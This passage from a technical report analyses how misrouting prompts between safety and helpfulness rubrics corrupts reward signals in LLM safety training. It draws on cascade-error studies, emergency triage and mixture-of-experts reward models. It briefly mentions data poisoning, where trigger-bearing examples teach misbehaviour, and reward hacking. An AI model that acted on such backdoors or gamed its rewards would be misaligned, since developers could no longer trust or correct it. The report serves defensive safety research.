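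ShaPO, the method Yang and colleagues propose, trains the policy so that small changes to the parameters most closely tied to safety don't undo what it has learned. One version had the highest win rate at every noise level, but that version also gets its training signal from an existing safety model that had learned from PKU-SafeRLHF's original labels. Its success is therefore good evidence for adding a second source of judgment that doesn't share the same errors, but only weak evidence that training can tolerate wrong labels.

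The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a reward model passes its test if it puts the right response first by any margin, while a policy needs a large margin to behave well. If a share e of the labels on similar pairs is reversed at random, the difference in score that best fits the data under DPO is:

score difference = ln((1 − e) ÷ e)

If a fraction e of the labels is reversed at random, the log-odds in favor of the safe response are ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 when 10% are reversed, 1.4 at 20% and 0.4 at 40%. The safe response still ranks higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. But the preference for it becomes much weaker, and a policy with a weak preference will sometimes give the unsafe response. Random errors at low rates are therefore often tolerable, but not harmless.

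### Why small concentrated errors can do more damage

In both label-noise experiments, every example had the same chance of being corrupted. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, argue that real feedback isn't like this, because some comparisons are much easier to get wrong than others. If ρ is the chance that a particular example has the wrong label, its average contribution to training is:

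expected loss = (1 − ρ) × loss with the right label + ρ × loss with the wrong label

When ρ is small for every example, the right label always dominates, but where ρ is near 100%, the reward model learns the wrong answer. This matches the earlier GRPO calculation for spread-out and concentrated errors. Studies of data poisoning generally support this, since a few planted examples that share a recognizable trigger can teach a model to misbehave whenever the trigger appears.

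Pan and colleagues propose estimating ρ for each example using a small set of clean labels, then correcting the loss. They report that this works better than methods that assume a single error rate. However, their correction requires the chances of marking a good response bad and a bad response good to add up to less than one. In a cluster where the router misses every harmful prompt and the helpfulness rubric always prefers compliance, both chances are close to one, so the correction doesn't apply. Pan and colleagues also note that such error rates generally can't be worked out from the noisy labels alone.

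Correct labels on other prompts might still protect the cluster, and Kumar and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Before training, their models gave harmful responses to about 85% of test prompts on average, because they started from versions with the safety training removed. After standard DPO on the cleaned data, the rate was 16.5% in well-covered categories of harm and 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. So refusal spread to kinds of request that were rare in training, but unevenly, with rates of 24% for malware and 36% for fraud. These categories had few examples, but the examples were correct, whereas a misrouted cluster has wrong ones.

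Results are usually averaged over all test prompts, which could also hide this kind of damage. Suppose a cluster makes up 4% of the test prompts, and misrouting raises the rate of harmful responses there from 20% to 100%. The overall rate would rise by only 3.2 points. When Kumar and colleagues repeated standard DPO on Qwen3-8B with three random seeds, the harmful response rates on their three safety benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 10 points. A 3.2-point rise could easily be mistaken for variation between seeds.

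## Cascade error analysis: how much of the final error starts upstream

When a rubric pipeline gives a response the wrong score, the developer must decide whether to work on the router or the judge. The same choice comes up in any cascade, a chain of classifiers in which each stage acts on the previous stage's output. Researchers in other fields have estimated how much of a cascade's final error starts upstream, at an earlier stage.

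### Splitting the error between two stages

With two stages, the overall error rate is a weighted average:

P(error) = P(route right) × P(error given route right) + P(route wrong) × P(error given route wrong)

Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant answer, and an error means that the compliant answer scores higher. The router labels 950 prompts correctly, and the judge makes an error on 10% of those. The other 50 go to the helpfulness rubric, where the compliant answer wins 90% of the time. With these invented figures:

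P(error) = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

Of the 140 errors, 45 (32%) are on misrouted prompts. A perfect router wouldn't remove all 45, because the judge would still make some errors under the right rubric. If the misrouted prompts are no harder than the rest, the judge would still get 5 of the 50 misrouted prompts wrong, so perfect routing would remove 40 errors, or 29% of the total.

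The gap between the two conditional error rates, here 80 percentage points, measures how much a wrong route raises the chance of a final error. *ReCAPA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an error propagation rate for AI agents that carry out long tasks, as the chance of an error a given number of steps after a mistake minus the chance of an error the same number of steps after a correct action. Multiplying the gap by the share of wrong routes gives the share of cases with errors that correct routing would avoid: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 40 in 1,000.

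The upstream share depends on the judge as well as the router. With the same router and a better judge that made errors on only 2% of the correctly routed prompts, there would be 19 errors on those prompts, and the misrouted prompts would account for 45 of the 64 errors, or 70%.

### Mistakes that no later stage can repair

A later stage can sometimes make up for an early mistake, but in many cascades it cannot. Armano (2016), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Progressive Filtering*, notes that a top-down chain of classifiers has to make several correct decisions in a row and usually cannot recover from errors at the top.

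Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, built a chain of this kind for tweets. The first classifier labels each tweet as offensive or inoffensive. A second checks whether the tweets labeled offensive have an identifiable target, and a third sorts those targets into individuals, groups and others. An offensive tweet that the first classifier labels inoffensive never reaches the other two. They can't correct the opposite mistake either, because they have no label for inoffensive tweets.

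Ren and colleagues ran the chain on 1,321 tweets and counted a result as correct only if every level was right. Accuracy was 0.717, and they report that 19.6% of the errors began at the first stage.

The 19.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The chain was wrong on 28.3% of tweets, so if 19.6% of those errors began at the first classifier, it would have been wrong on less than 6% of all tweets. But in separate runs on the same validation set, that classifier had an average F1 score of 0.774 across its two classes. If about a third of those tweets are offensive, as in the training data, that score means it was wrong on at least 17% of them. The 19.6% may actually be a share of all tweets, in which case about 69% of the errors began at the first stage. This chain is also the published case most like a safety router, since its first step is a yes-or-no decision about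 whether a text is objectionable.

### Faulty inputs or hard inputs

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of cascade. It used language models to turn peer reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into reference material for testing AI reviewers. An early step sorts each comment into categories such as experiments or writing. When a paper's authors dispute a comment, a later step uses the meta-review, which sums up the discussion, to decide who was right. PhD students checked the results for 50 papers, and Deng and colleagues weighted each result by the comment's word count.

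The later step was wrong 31.41% of the time when the category was right and 47.45% of the time when it was wrong. Only 11% of the material had a wrong category, so that material accounted for just 15.73% of the later step's errors. For disputes between reviewers, which pass through an extra grouping step, the corresponding share was 3.17%, but this means little because only two entries had upstream faults. Taken literally, it implies an error rate of about 2% for faulty entries and 25% for sound ones.

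Wrong categories probably didn't cause the whole 16-point gap in the author disputes. Deng and colleagues found that errors clustered by paper, with every decision right for 48% of papers and every decision wrong for 18%. They suggest that some discussions are hard to judge. An ambiguous comment may be difficult both to categorize and to adjudicate, and correcting its category wouldn't make it easier to adjudicate. Similarly, a harmful request embedded in elaborate fiction might mislead both the router and the judge.

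A wrong category should also matter less here than a wrong rubric does in training, because the later step relies on the meta-review whatever the category, while a wrong rubric changes the standard for judging.

### Replacing the first stage's output with the truth

Oracle substitution avoids some of this guesswork. The researcher replaces the first stage's output with the true label, reruns the later stage on the same inputs, and takes the change in errors as the upstream share. In a rubric pipeline, people would relabel the prompts, and the judge would rescore stored responses under the rubrics those labels select. The researcher could also train a second policy on the corrected labels, which takes more compute.

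*Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that answers requests such as "find the highest bar in the lower right chart" on a screenshot full of charts. The first stage picks out and crops a chart, and the second finds the requested element inside it. The system failed on 174 of 414 test requests. In 150 of those failures (86.2%), the first stage had chosen the right chart. The other 24 (13.8%) followed a first-stage mistake.

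They also ran the second stage on the true charts:

| | Right with the true chart | Wrong with the true chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with the system's own crop** | 222 | 18 | 240 |
| **Wrong with the system's own crop** | 30 | 144 | 174 |
| **Total** | 252 | 162 | 414 |

The substitution fixed 30 of the 174 failures (17.2%) but turned 18 successes into failures, for a net gain of 12 (6.9% of the original failures). The upstream share is therefore 13.8%, 17.2% or 6.9%, depending on the method.

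The methods differ partly because of what counts as a correct first stage. Zhang and colleagues counted a crop as correct if its overlap with the true chart was more than half of the total area the two covered. Such a crop can still cut off the element the user asked for, and they think this happened in 15 of the 30 repaired failures. The other 15 followed a first-stage mistake. The remaining 9 failures that followed a first-stage mistake persisted even with the true chart, so repairing them would require work on both stages. Oracle substitution at the first stage alone attributes none of these errors to the router, even though fixing only the second stage might not repair them.

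The 18 spoiled successes suggest another problem with oracle substitution, which is that it may understate what a better first stage could achieve after retraining. The second stage was trained on charts with randomly altered crops so that it would cope with the first stage's imprecision, and a stage that has learned to work with imperfect inputs may do worse on perfect ones. Some of the 18 may also be borderline cases that any small change would turn into failures.

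This could happen with rubrics too. Kawabata and Sugawara's judge learned to reject rubrics that seem misleading. If a developer trained such a judge alongside an unreliable router, the judge might keep rejecting some sound rubrics after the developer corrected the router. The substituted labels also have to be right, which is hard to ensure for disputed prompts.

### Why a small upstream share is weak reassurance

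The table compares the invented router with the two cascades that have usable figures. The last column assumes that the inputs the first stage gets wrong are no harder than the others.

| | First stage wrong | Error rate after a right first stage | Error rate after a wrong first stage | Share of errors after a wrong first stage | Share a perfect first stage would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
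| **Invented router** | 5% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 29% |
| **Author disputes** (Deng and colleagues) | 11% | 31% | 47% | 16% | 5% |
| **Finding chart elements** (Zhang and colleagues) | 9% | 40% | 63% | 14% | 5% |

In both real systems, most errors happened even though the first stage was right, so a developer with a similar pipeline should probably work on the second stage first. But the first stage's share of errors is low partly because the second stage does badly even with good inputs. Telling an outright refusal from full compliance is easier than the second-stage task in either system, so a judge with the right rubric should make fewer errors, and the router's share could be much larger.

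The real systems also recover from many early mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' system succeeded on 14 of the 38 requests where its first stage failed, often because the badly drawn crop still contained the right element. Recovery is less likely when a harmful prompt is sent to the wrong rubric, because even an accurate judge will then favor compliance.

Counting errors also ignores their severity. A refusal scored too low because of its tone counts the same as criminal instructions scored too high.

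Finally, neither system trains on its own mistakes. If the chart system picks the wrong chart, the user gets one bad answer and the next request is unaffected. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reward changes the policy, so the share of error that starts upstream can grow during training even if the router's miss rate stays the same. If the policy still refuses every prompt the router misses early in training, an audit at that point could find almost no upstream damage, even if the router misses many prompts.

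### Passing on more than one label

Most cascades pass on only the first stage's best guess, so a router that gives a prompt a 51% chance of being harmless selects the same rubric as one that gives it 99%. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the problem of cascading errors*, proposed a remedy for language-processing pipelines, where one program might work out the grammar of a sentence before another works out its meaning. They treat the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, with one variable for each task. The method draws a label for the first task according to its probabilities, then a label for the next task given the first, and so on. It repeats this many times and chooses the most common final answer. An answer can therefore win because several early labels lead to it, even if none of them was the best guess.

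Another way to keep the alternatives is to multiply the probabilities along each path through the chain and choose the most probable path. Armano cites a comparison by Dumais and Chen that found no difference in performance between this method and strict top-down decisions.

For safety labels, choosing the single most probable path could lead a router to treat a prompt as harmless when it is probably harmful. Suppose the router gives a prompt a 60% chance of being harmful, split evenly among three categories of harm, and a 40% chance of being harmless. The most probable path is "harmless", at 40% against 20% for each category of harm. To avoid this error, a developer would need to add up the probabilities of all the categories that call for refusal before comparing them with the rest.

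In a rubric pipeline, averaging the scores from both rubrics, weighted by the router's probabilities, may have no effect under standard GRPO. Take the earlier example of three refusals and one compliance, with scores of +1 and −1, and suppose the router gives the harmful prompt a 70% chance of being harmless. The averaged reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 for compliance and −0.4 for each refusal. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the router had been certain the prompt was harmless.

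Drawing one rubric at random each time the prompt comes up would preserve the doubt about which rubric applies. Compliance would get +1.73 on 70% of occasions and −1.73 on the other 30%, for an average of +0.69, which still favors compliance but less strongly. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also help, because the averaged rewards would stay small.

All of this depends on accurate probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, as Park, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. They developed a correction that uses a separate set of labeled examples and has a mathematical guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as those examples, so it doesn't cover adversarial inputs. The corrected probabilities could therefore be wrong for disguised requests, where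 low confidence from the router matters most.

Park and colleagues also use confidence to decide when to call a better model. A fast classifier answers if it is confident enough, and a slower, more accurate one handles the rest. The developer limits how much error this may add compared with always using the slow model, and the method sets a confidence threshold that keeps the added error within that limit with high probability. A router could similarly send low-confidence prompts to a stronger model. But the limit applies to the average over all inputs, so an allowed 1% of added error could fall entirely on prompts in one language.

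### Making all the decisions in one model

Joint modeling removes the hand-over between stages by training one model to make every decision. Ren and colleagues compared their three separate classifiers with a joint model that reads each tweet once and predicts all three levels. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes at each level:

| | Separate classifiers | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive or not** | 0.794 | 0.780 |
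| **Identifiable target or not** | 0.709 | 0.638 |
| **Kind of target** | 0.590 | 0.583 |
| **Parameters** | 328.5 million | 109.5 million |
| **Inference time** | 12.4 ms | 7.4 ms |

The separate classifiers did better than the joint model at every level but needed three times the parameters and 1.67 times the time. The largest gap was in deciding whether there was an identifiable target, where one answer is about 7.5 times as common as the other. Ren and colleagues think the joint model did worse there because its shared part had to serve all three tasks. They trained each system only once for this comparison. In their repeated runs of the separate classifiers, scores at that level had a standard deviation of 0.037, so the gap of 0.071 is suggestive, while the gap of 0.007 for the kind of target could easily be chance.

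The comparison also doesn't test the main reason for joint modeling. Each level had its own test set, and the sets for the two lower levels contained only tweets that people had labeled offensive. The scores therefore measure how well each system does when the first decision is perfect, but they don't measure which system makes fewer mistakes from start to finish.

The counterpart in a rubric pipeline would be a single judge that chooses which rules apply while scoring the response. Unlike a router that reads only the prompt, it could use the response as a clue to what the user was asking for. But it would have to apply the whole policy at once, without the small, specific questions that Mu and colleagues recommend.

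## What emergency triage teaches about missed cases

A router that is unsure about a prompt has to risk either missing a harmful prompt or over-flagging a harmless one, and emergency departments face the same kind of choice with every patient. When patients arrive faster than doctors can see them, a nurse asks what is wrong, takes a few measurements and assigns a level of urgency, which determines how long the patient waits and often which part of the department treats them. Triage is a form of routing, done under time pressure and with little of the evidence that will exist a few hours later. Undertriage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the condition requires, which corresponds to missing a harmful prompt. Overtriage is the reverse and corresponds to over-flagging.

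### How often nurses misjudge urgency

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (most urgent) to level V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020.

Hospital records don't show how urgent a case really was, so the researchers reconstructed it from the care that followed. Five emergency physicians and three nurses sorted treatments and other events into four ranks, with lifesaving measures in the first hour at the top. The researchers also counted the kinds of resources each patient used, such as blood tests or scans. Their algorithm classified level III patients as undertriaged if they turned out to need something from the top two ranks, and level II or III patients as overtriaged if they used fewer than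 two kinds of resources. Clinicians who reviewed 200 random records without knowing the algorithm's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

By this standard, nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, with 3.3% undertriaged and 28.9% overtriaged. The 3.3% is a share of all patients, few of whom were critically ill. Among patients who needed care from the top two ranks, only 65.9% had received level I or II, so triage missed about a third. (The 65.9% is called sensitivity in medicine and is the same as recall.) The study's figures imply that these patients made up about 3% of visits. If nurses had missed every one of them, the overall undertriage rate would still have been only about 5%. A router's overall accuracy can likewise hide its miss rate.

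The most obvious emergencies were easier to catch. Of the patients who needed lifesaving care within an hour, 14.1% were assigned level III or below, though another 46.8% were assigned level II instead of level I. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) reports a similar pattern from another set of hospitals, where the same index undertriaged 11% of patients who died in the emergency department but 40% of those who later needed intensive or coronary care.

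After adjusting for other factors, Sax and colleagues also found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients, and Black men had a 41.0% higher risk than white women. The risk was about 30% higher for people taking insulin or sulfonylureas (another kind of diabetes drug) and 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care. In about 12,000 visits, nurses assigned level III to patients who then needed concentrated dextrose, usually a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients took diabetes drugs. Nurses could check for use of these drugs when patients arrive, and Sax and colleagues suggest flagging it automatically.

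Such patterns may not carry over to other hospitals. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 96,071 visits to a Brazilian hospital where the treating doctor entered a second urgency level at the end of each visit. The risk of undertriage rose with age in Brazil, while in California it was highest for adults under 30. The Brazilian nurses also undertriaged and overtriaged patients at similar rates, roughly 9% and 8%. Some of these differences may come from how each study defined the correct urgency level, but a developer would be unwise to rely on another team's list of weak spots.

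Neither method perfectly identifies the correct triage level for every patient. Some patients get worse after triage in ways nobody could have predicted. Hinson and colleagues also note that the triage level influences how many tests doctors order, so some overtriaged patients probably had enough tests to make their level look correct. The California figures are for version 4 of the index, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

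### Why trauma centers tolerate false alarms

Before or soon after an injured person arrives, trauma centers decide whether to call a full team or a smaller one. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) lists about a dozen roles in a typical full team, including a surgeon, an anesthesiologist and a radiology technologist. The smaller team is usually an emergency physician and nurses until the surgeon arrives. Very low blood pressure or a gunshot wound to the chest calls for the full team, while a fall from more than 20 feet may need only the smaller one.

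The surgeons' Committee on Trauma considers undertriage below 5% and overtriage below 35% optimal. The overtriage limit is much looser because an unnecessary team wastes staff time and may delay someone else's care, but a badly injured person without a surgeon may die. Early signs are also ambiguous, so a center can't catch nearly all the serious injuries without calling the team for many people who turn out to be fine. Mirhaghi observes that triage staff who lack quick diagnostic tests tend to choose the higher level for this reason.

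Undertriage doesn't always lead to harm. AAST, an association of trauma surgeons, describes a center with an undertriage rate of 16%, where only 14% of the undertriaged patients were at high risk. High-risk patients were those who died or needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding. The usual definition of undertriage relies on an injury score, which doesn't measure whether a full team would have helped.

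### The probability at which flagging pays

The reasoning behind these targets can be turned into a rule. Let p be the probability that a case is serious, C_under the cost of missing a serious case, and C_over the cost of a false alarm. Then:

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_over

expected cost of not flagging = p × C_under

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_over is less than p × C_under, which rearranges to:

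p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a case is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Among cases right at that lower threshold, 20 of every 21 flagged would be false alarms, and flagging them would still be no worse than letting them through.

For a prompt router, flagging means choosing the refusal rubric. Suppose a router sorts 1,000 prompts by their probability of being harmful, and its probabilities are accurate. It gives 50 prompts a probability of 60%, 150 prompts 10%, and the other 800 prompts 1%. The groups then contain 30, 15 and 8 harmful prompts. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 20:

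| Rule | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 50% | 23 | 20 | 480 |
| Flag above 4.8% | 8 | 155 | 315 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 947 | 947 |

A router that picks the more likely label follows the first rule and misses 43% of the harmful prompts. The second rule cuts the miss rate to 15% but flags nearly eight times as many harmless prompts.

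In a hospital, an overtriaged patient is usually seen sooner, while others wait longer. When a router over-flags a prompt, it harms people who later ask similar harmless questions and get refusals. They might be nurses asking about overdoses, or speakers of a language the router handles badly. The developer who decides that a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm is little affected by either directly, which is a reason to state the ratio openly and to count false alarms separately for each group of users.

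One ratio is also unlikely to suit every kind of harm. If a miss were 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, the threshold would be 0.1%. For mildly insulting jokes, where a miss might be only twice as bad, it would be 33%.

All of this requires accurate probabilities. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each triage decision. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 cases, including all 23 emergencies that they undertriaged. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers for review would have caught none of those 23. A classifier's numerical score may be more informative than a chatbot's stated confidence, but the developer would need to check it against labeled examples before relying on a threshold as low as 4.8%.

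### What the ChatGPT Health test found

The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found undertriage rates from 2% to 17% and overtriage rates from 8% to 29%, in studies that defined the errors differently. In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a much higher figure in *Nature Medicine*, from a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service.

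Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 medical specialties, and three physicians agreed on the right urgency for each. The researchers presented each scenario in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether someone had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 interactions. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of the emergencies, though it did well on textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

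It also made the opposite error. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company objected that it had designed the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test allowed only one message and required a choice from four levels of urgency. The researchers replied that their scenarios gave the model clean and complete information, so real patients' messages would probably not produce better results.

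Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, broke down the 52% figure. It comes from 33 errors in 64 answers to four scenarios, which cover only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). ChatGPT Health undertriaged asthma in 88% of answers (28 errors) and ketoacidosis in 16% (5 errors), so the average of the two is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

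They then gave the basic version of each scenario to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording and the form of the answer. On the same four emergencies, the undertriage rates were:

| | Answer includes a choice of A, B, C or D | Answer in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Original clinical wording** | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| **Reworded as a patient might write** | 20.8% | 50.0% |

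Every undertriaged prose answer to the reworded scenarios fell one level short. Typical advice for ketoacidosis was to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or the patient couldn't do one. Two AI judges scored only the main recommendation, not the conditional one, so this counted as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the prose answers made emergency care depend on something the patient would have to check or report. This supports OpenAI's objection, although nobody tested how the models would have responded to the patient's reply.

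The reanalysis by Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and each rate in the table comes from 48 answers or fewer. It also doesn't show that the models triage asthma correctly, because most answers in every format recommended less than emergency care when the scenario gave only symptoms. But the physician who reviewed a sample of answers doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, so the answer key may be wrong.

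Newer models appear to miss fewer urgent cases. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in answers from older models or other physicians. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

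How the 52% arose matters more to someone building a router than the figure itself. The system handled strokes correctly but repeatedly failed on one less obvious condition, so a test set of blatant cases would have missed the problem. Part of the measured error came from forcing conditional advice into a single category, and a router with only two labels does the same to dual-use questions that call for a partial answer.

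### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

Sax and colleagues could find the missed patients because those patients later needed intensive care. The Brazilian doctors relabeled every patient once they knew how the visit had ended. In training, nobody acts on the policy's answer, so no later injury or crime can reveal that the router mislabeled the prompt. The reward can't reveal it either, because it depends on the same label. Unless the developer adds a check, the error stays uncorrected.

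A misrouted prompt can also change the model's answers to later, similar requests, whereas undertriage can kill a patient but doesn't make the next patient's condition harder to recognize.

This complicates the cost formula, which gives every miss the same cost, even though misses do more damage when concentrated in a recognizable group. False alarms also do more damage when concentrated. In the earlier example, flagging the whole middle group would reward refusals on 135 harmless prompts as well as 15 harmful ones, even if the policy could tell them apart. The costs are therefore better estimated for groups of similar prompts than for individual prompts.

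Training has no patient waiting, so a developer can hold back those 150 doubtful prompts until a person or a stronger model has labeled them. Dropping them would be easier, but they probably include many of the disguised requests that matter most for training the policy. Triage nurses seldom face this problem, since few patients try to make an emergency look trivial.

### Retriage

Hospitals can retriage patients, which means assessing them again and changing the urgency level if their condition has changed or the first assessment was wrong. In a sample protocol from the American College of Surgeons, the deterioration of a previously stable patient is reason enough to call the full trauma team.

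A reliable second look also reduces the need for false alarms. If retriage catches a share r of the missed cases before they do any harm, the average cost of a miss falls to (1 − r) × C_under. With a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm and r at 75%, that cost falls from 20 to 5, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 1/6, or about 17%. The router in the example could then send the middle group to the helpfulness rubric, which would reduce the number of over-flagged prompts from 155 to 20. (This leaves out the cost of the second look.)

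But a second look needs new evidence, because a router that reads the same prompt again will usually return the same label. In a training pipeline, that evidence could come from a better classifier, a later turn in the conversation, or the policy's own responses, which a separate safety check could score. A change in behavior could also trigger a review. If the policy has always refused a prompt labeled harmless and then starts to comply, either it has unlearned a needless refusal or a labeling error that previously had no effect has begun to affect training. A person can often tell which by reading the prompt.

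Correcting a label changes later updates but doesn't undo earlier ones, so a developer who finds a misrouted group late in training may have to restore a copy of the model saved before it began to comply.

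## Mixture-of-experts reward models and soft gating

In the pipelines described so far, people decided which criteria each label selects. A mixture-of-experts reward model learns more of this mapping during training. It has several scoring components, called experts, and a small network, called a gate, that acts as a router by setting how much each expert counts for a given prompt. The gate selects a single expert under hard routing, whereas under soft gating it weights the scores of several experts.

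A gate's mistake changes the score more when the experts disagree more. Choosing the wrong expert changes nothing if both have the same preferences. An expert that has learned little that applies to the prompt gives nearly random scores. The reversal described in earlier sections occurs only when the experts have opposite preferences.

### One expert for each kind of task

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, built a hard-routed reward model for a mostly Chinese dataset. A small gate sends each input to the expert for the most probable of five tasks: text creation, roleplay, chitchat, objective knowledge questions, and subjective knowledge questions. Quan trained the gate on task labels and then froze it. Each expert has five or six components for separate abilities, such as empathy in roleplay or correctness in factual answers, and another small network that combines their outputs into one reward.

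The argument for separate experts is that training on one task can hurt performance on another. Quan trained simple reward models, each on one task (roleplay, chitchat or text creation), and tested each model on all three. The models agreed with human preferences on 54% to 58% of pairs from their own task, but on only 50% to 52% of pairs from the other tasks.

Those cross-task results roughly indicate what happens when a gate picks the wrong expert. The share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, as in the section on experiments, averages about 0.13 for the right expert and 0.02 for the wrong one. The wrong expert is close to guessing, a much milder failure than the near −1 that a helpfulness rubric could produce on a harmful prompt. However, these simple models were barely better than chance even at their own tasks, so the finished experts may behave differently.

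With a 1.8-billion-parameter base, the full design agreed with people on 70.7% of ordinary preference pairs. A single reward model agreed on 58.2%, and three kinds of ensemble, which combine the scores of five models, agreed on at most 62.6%. Without the outer gate, the design still reached 67.0%, so most of the gain came from scoring abilities separately.

None of the five tasks or the abilities is about safety. A harmful request written as roleplay would go to the roleplay expert, which scores responses on qualities like personality, empathy and rich content. Even a perfect gate would send the request to that expert, because there is no safety category.

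### A weight for every objective

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM. In ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter language model reads the prompt and the response and predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, honesty and code style. Only one of the 19 is about safety, and it comes from 30,000 BeaverTails examples labeled safe or unsafe.

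The gate reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The reward is then:

reward = (weight₁ × adjusted rating₁) + … + (weight₁₉ × adjusted rating₁₉)

The adjustment deals with length. Most of the ratings rose with the verbosity rating, so the reward would have favored long answers whatever weights the gate chose. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

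adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

λ is set separately for each objective so that the adjusted rating has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Refusals are usually shorter than full answers, so the adjustment probably helps them a little on harmful prompts. But the correlation could reappear on prompts that differ from those in UltraFeedback.

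To train the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the rest of the model and used roughly a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets. The training loss for each pair is:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β × (reward of the preferred response − reward of the other)))

Here β is a scaling factor that started at 100 and changed during training. The loss falls when the gate moves weight to objectives that favor the preferred response. The gate receives no labels for harmful prompts, so it has to learn from the preferences when to give weight to safety.

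On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM got 89.0 overall and 92.2 on safety. The ordinary reward model whose language model it reused got 83.6 and 87.8. This supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings that the ordinary model didn't have.

The argument for letting the weights vary with the prompt is the same as the argument for separate rubrics. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), a paper on merging specialized models, also argues for varying the weights by prompt.

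### Gradual weights and sudden reversals

Soft gating sounds safer than hard routing because a small mistake changes the weights only a little. Whether it also changes the ranking depends on the scores. Suppose there are two objectives and a harmful prompt. A refusal scores 1 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness, while compliance scores 0 and 0.9. If w is the weight on safety:

reward for refusing = w + 0.1 × (1 − w)

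reward for complying = 0.9 × (1 − w)

Refusal scores higher only if w exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The table applies this to the usual group of three refusals and one compliance. The last two columns give the compliant response's advantage with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Safety weight | Reward for refusing | Reward for complying | Advantage, standard GRPO | Advantage, no division |
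|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.73 | −0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −1.73 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | +1.73 | +0.06 |
| 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.73 | +0.60 |

Lowering the safety weight from 0.6 to 0.4 flips the ranking. As with the averaged rubric scores in the section on cascades, standard GRPO then favors compliance as strongly as if the safety weight were 0, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without that division, the wrong update at 0.4 would be a tenth as large as at 0.

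Two other findings suggest that weights control less than they appear to. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that when an auxiliary reward takes over from the main one, changing the weights affects when the takeover starts but not where training ends up. *GDPO* (2026) reports that if one objective is much easier than the others, a model often maximizes that one regardless of the weights. Neither result is about learned gates, but both are reasons not to assume that a safety weight of 0.4 gives safety 40% of the influence on training.

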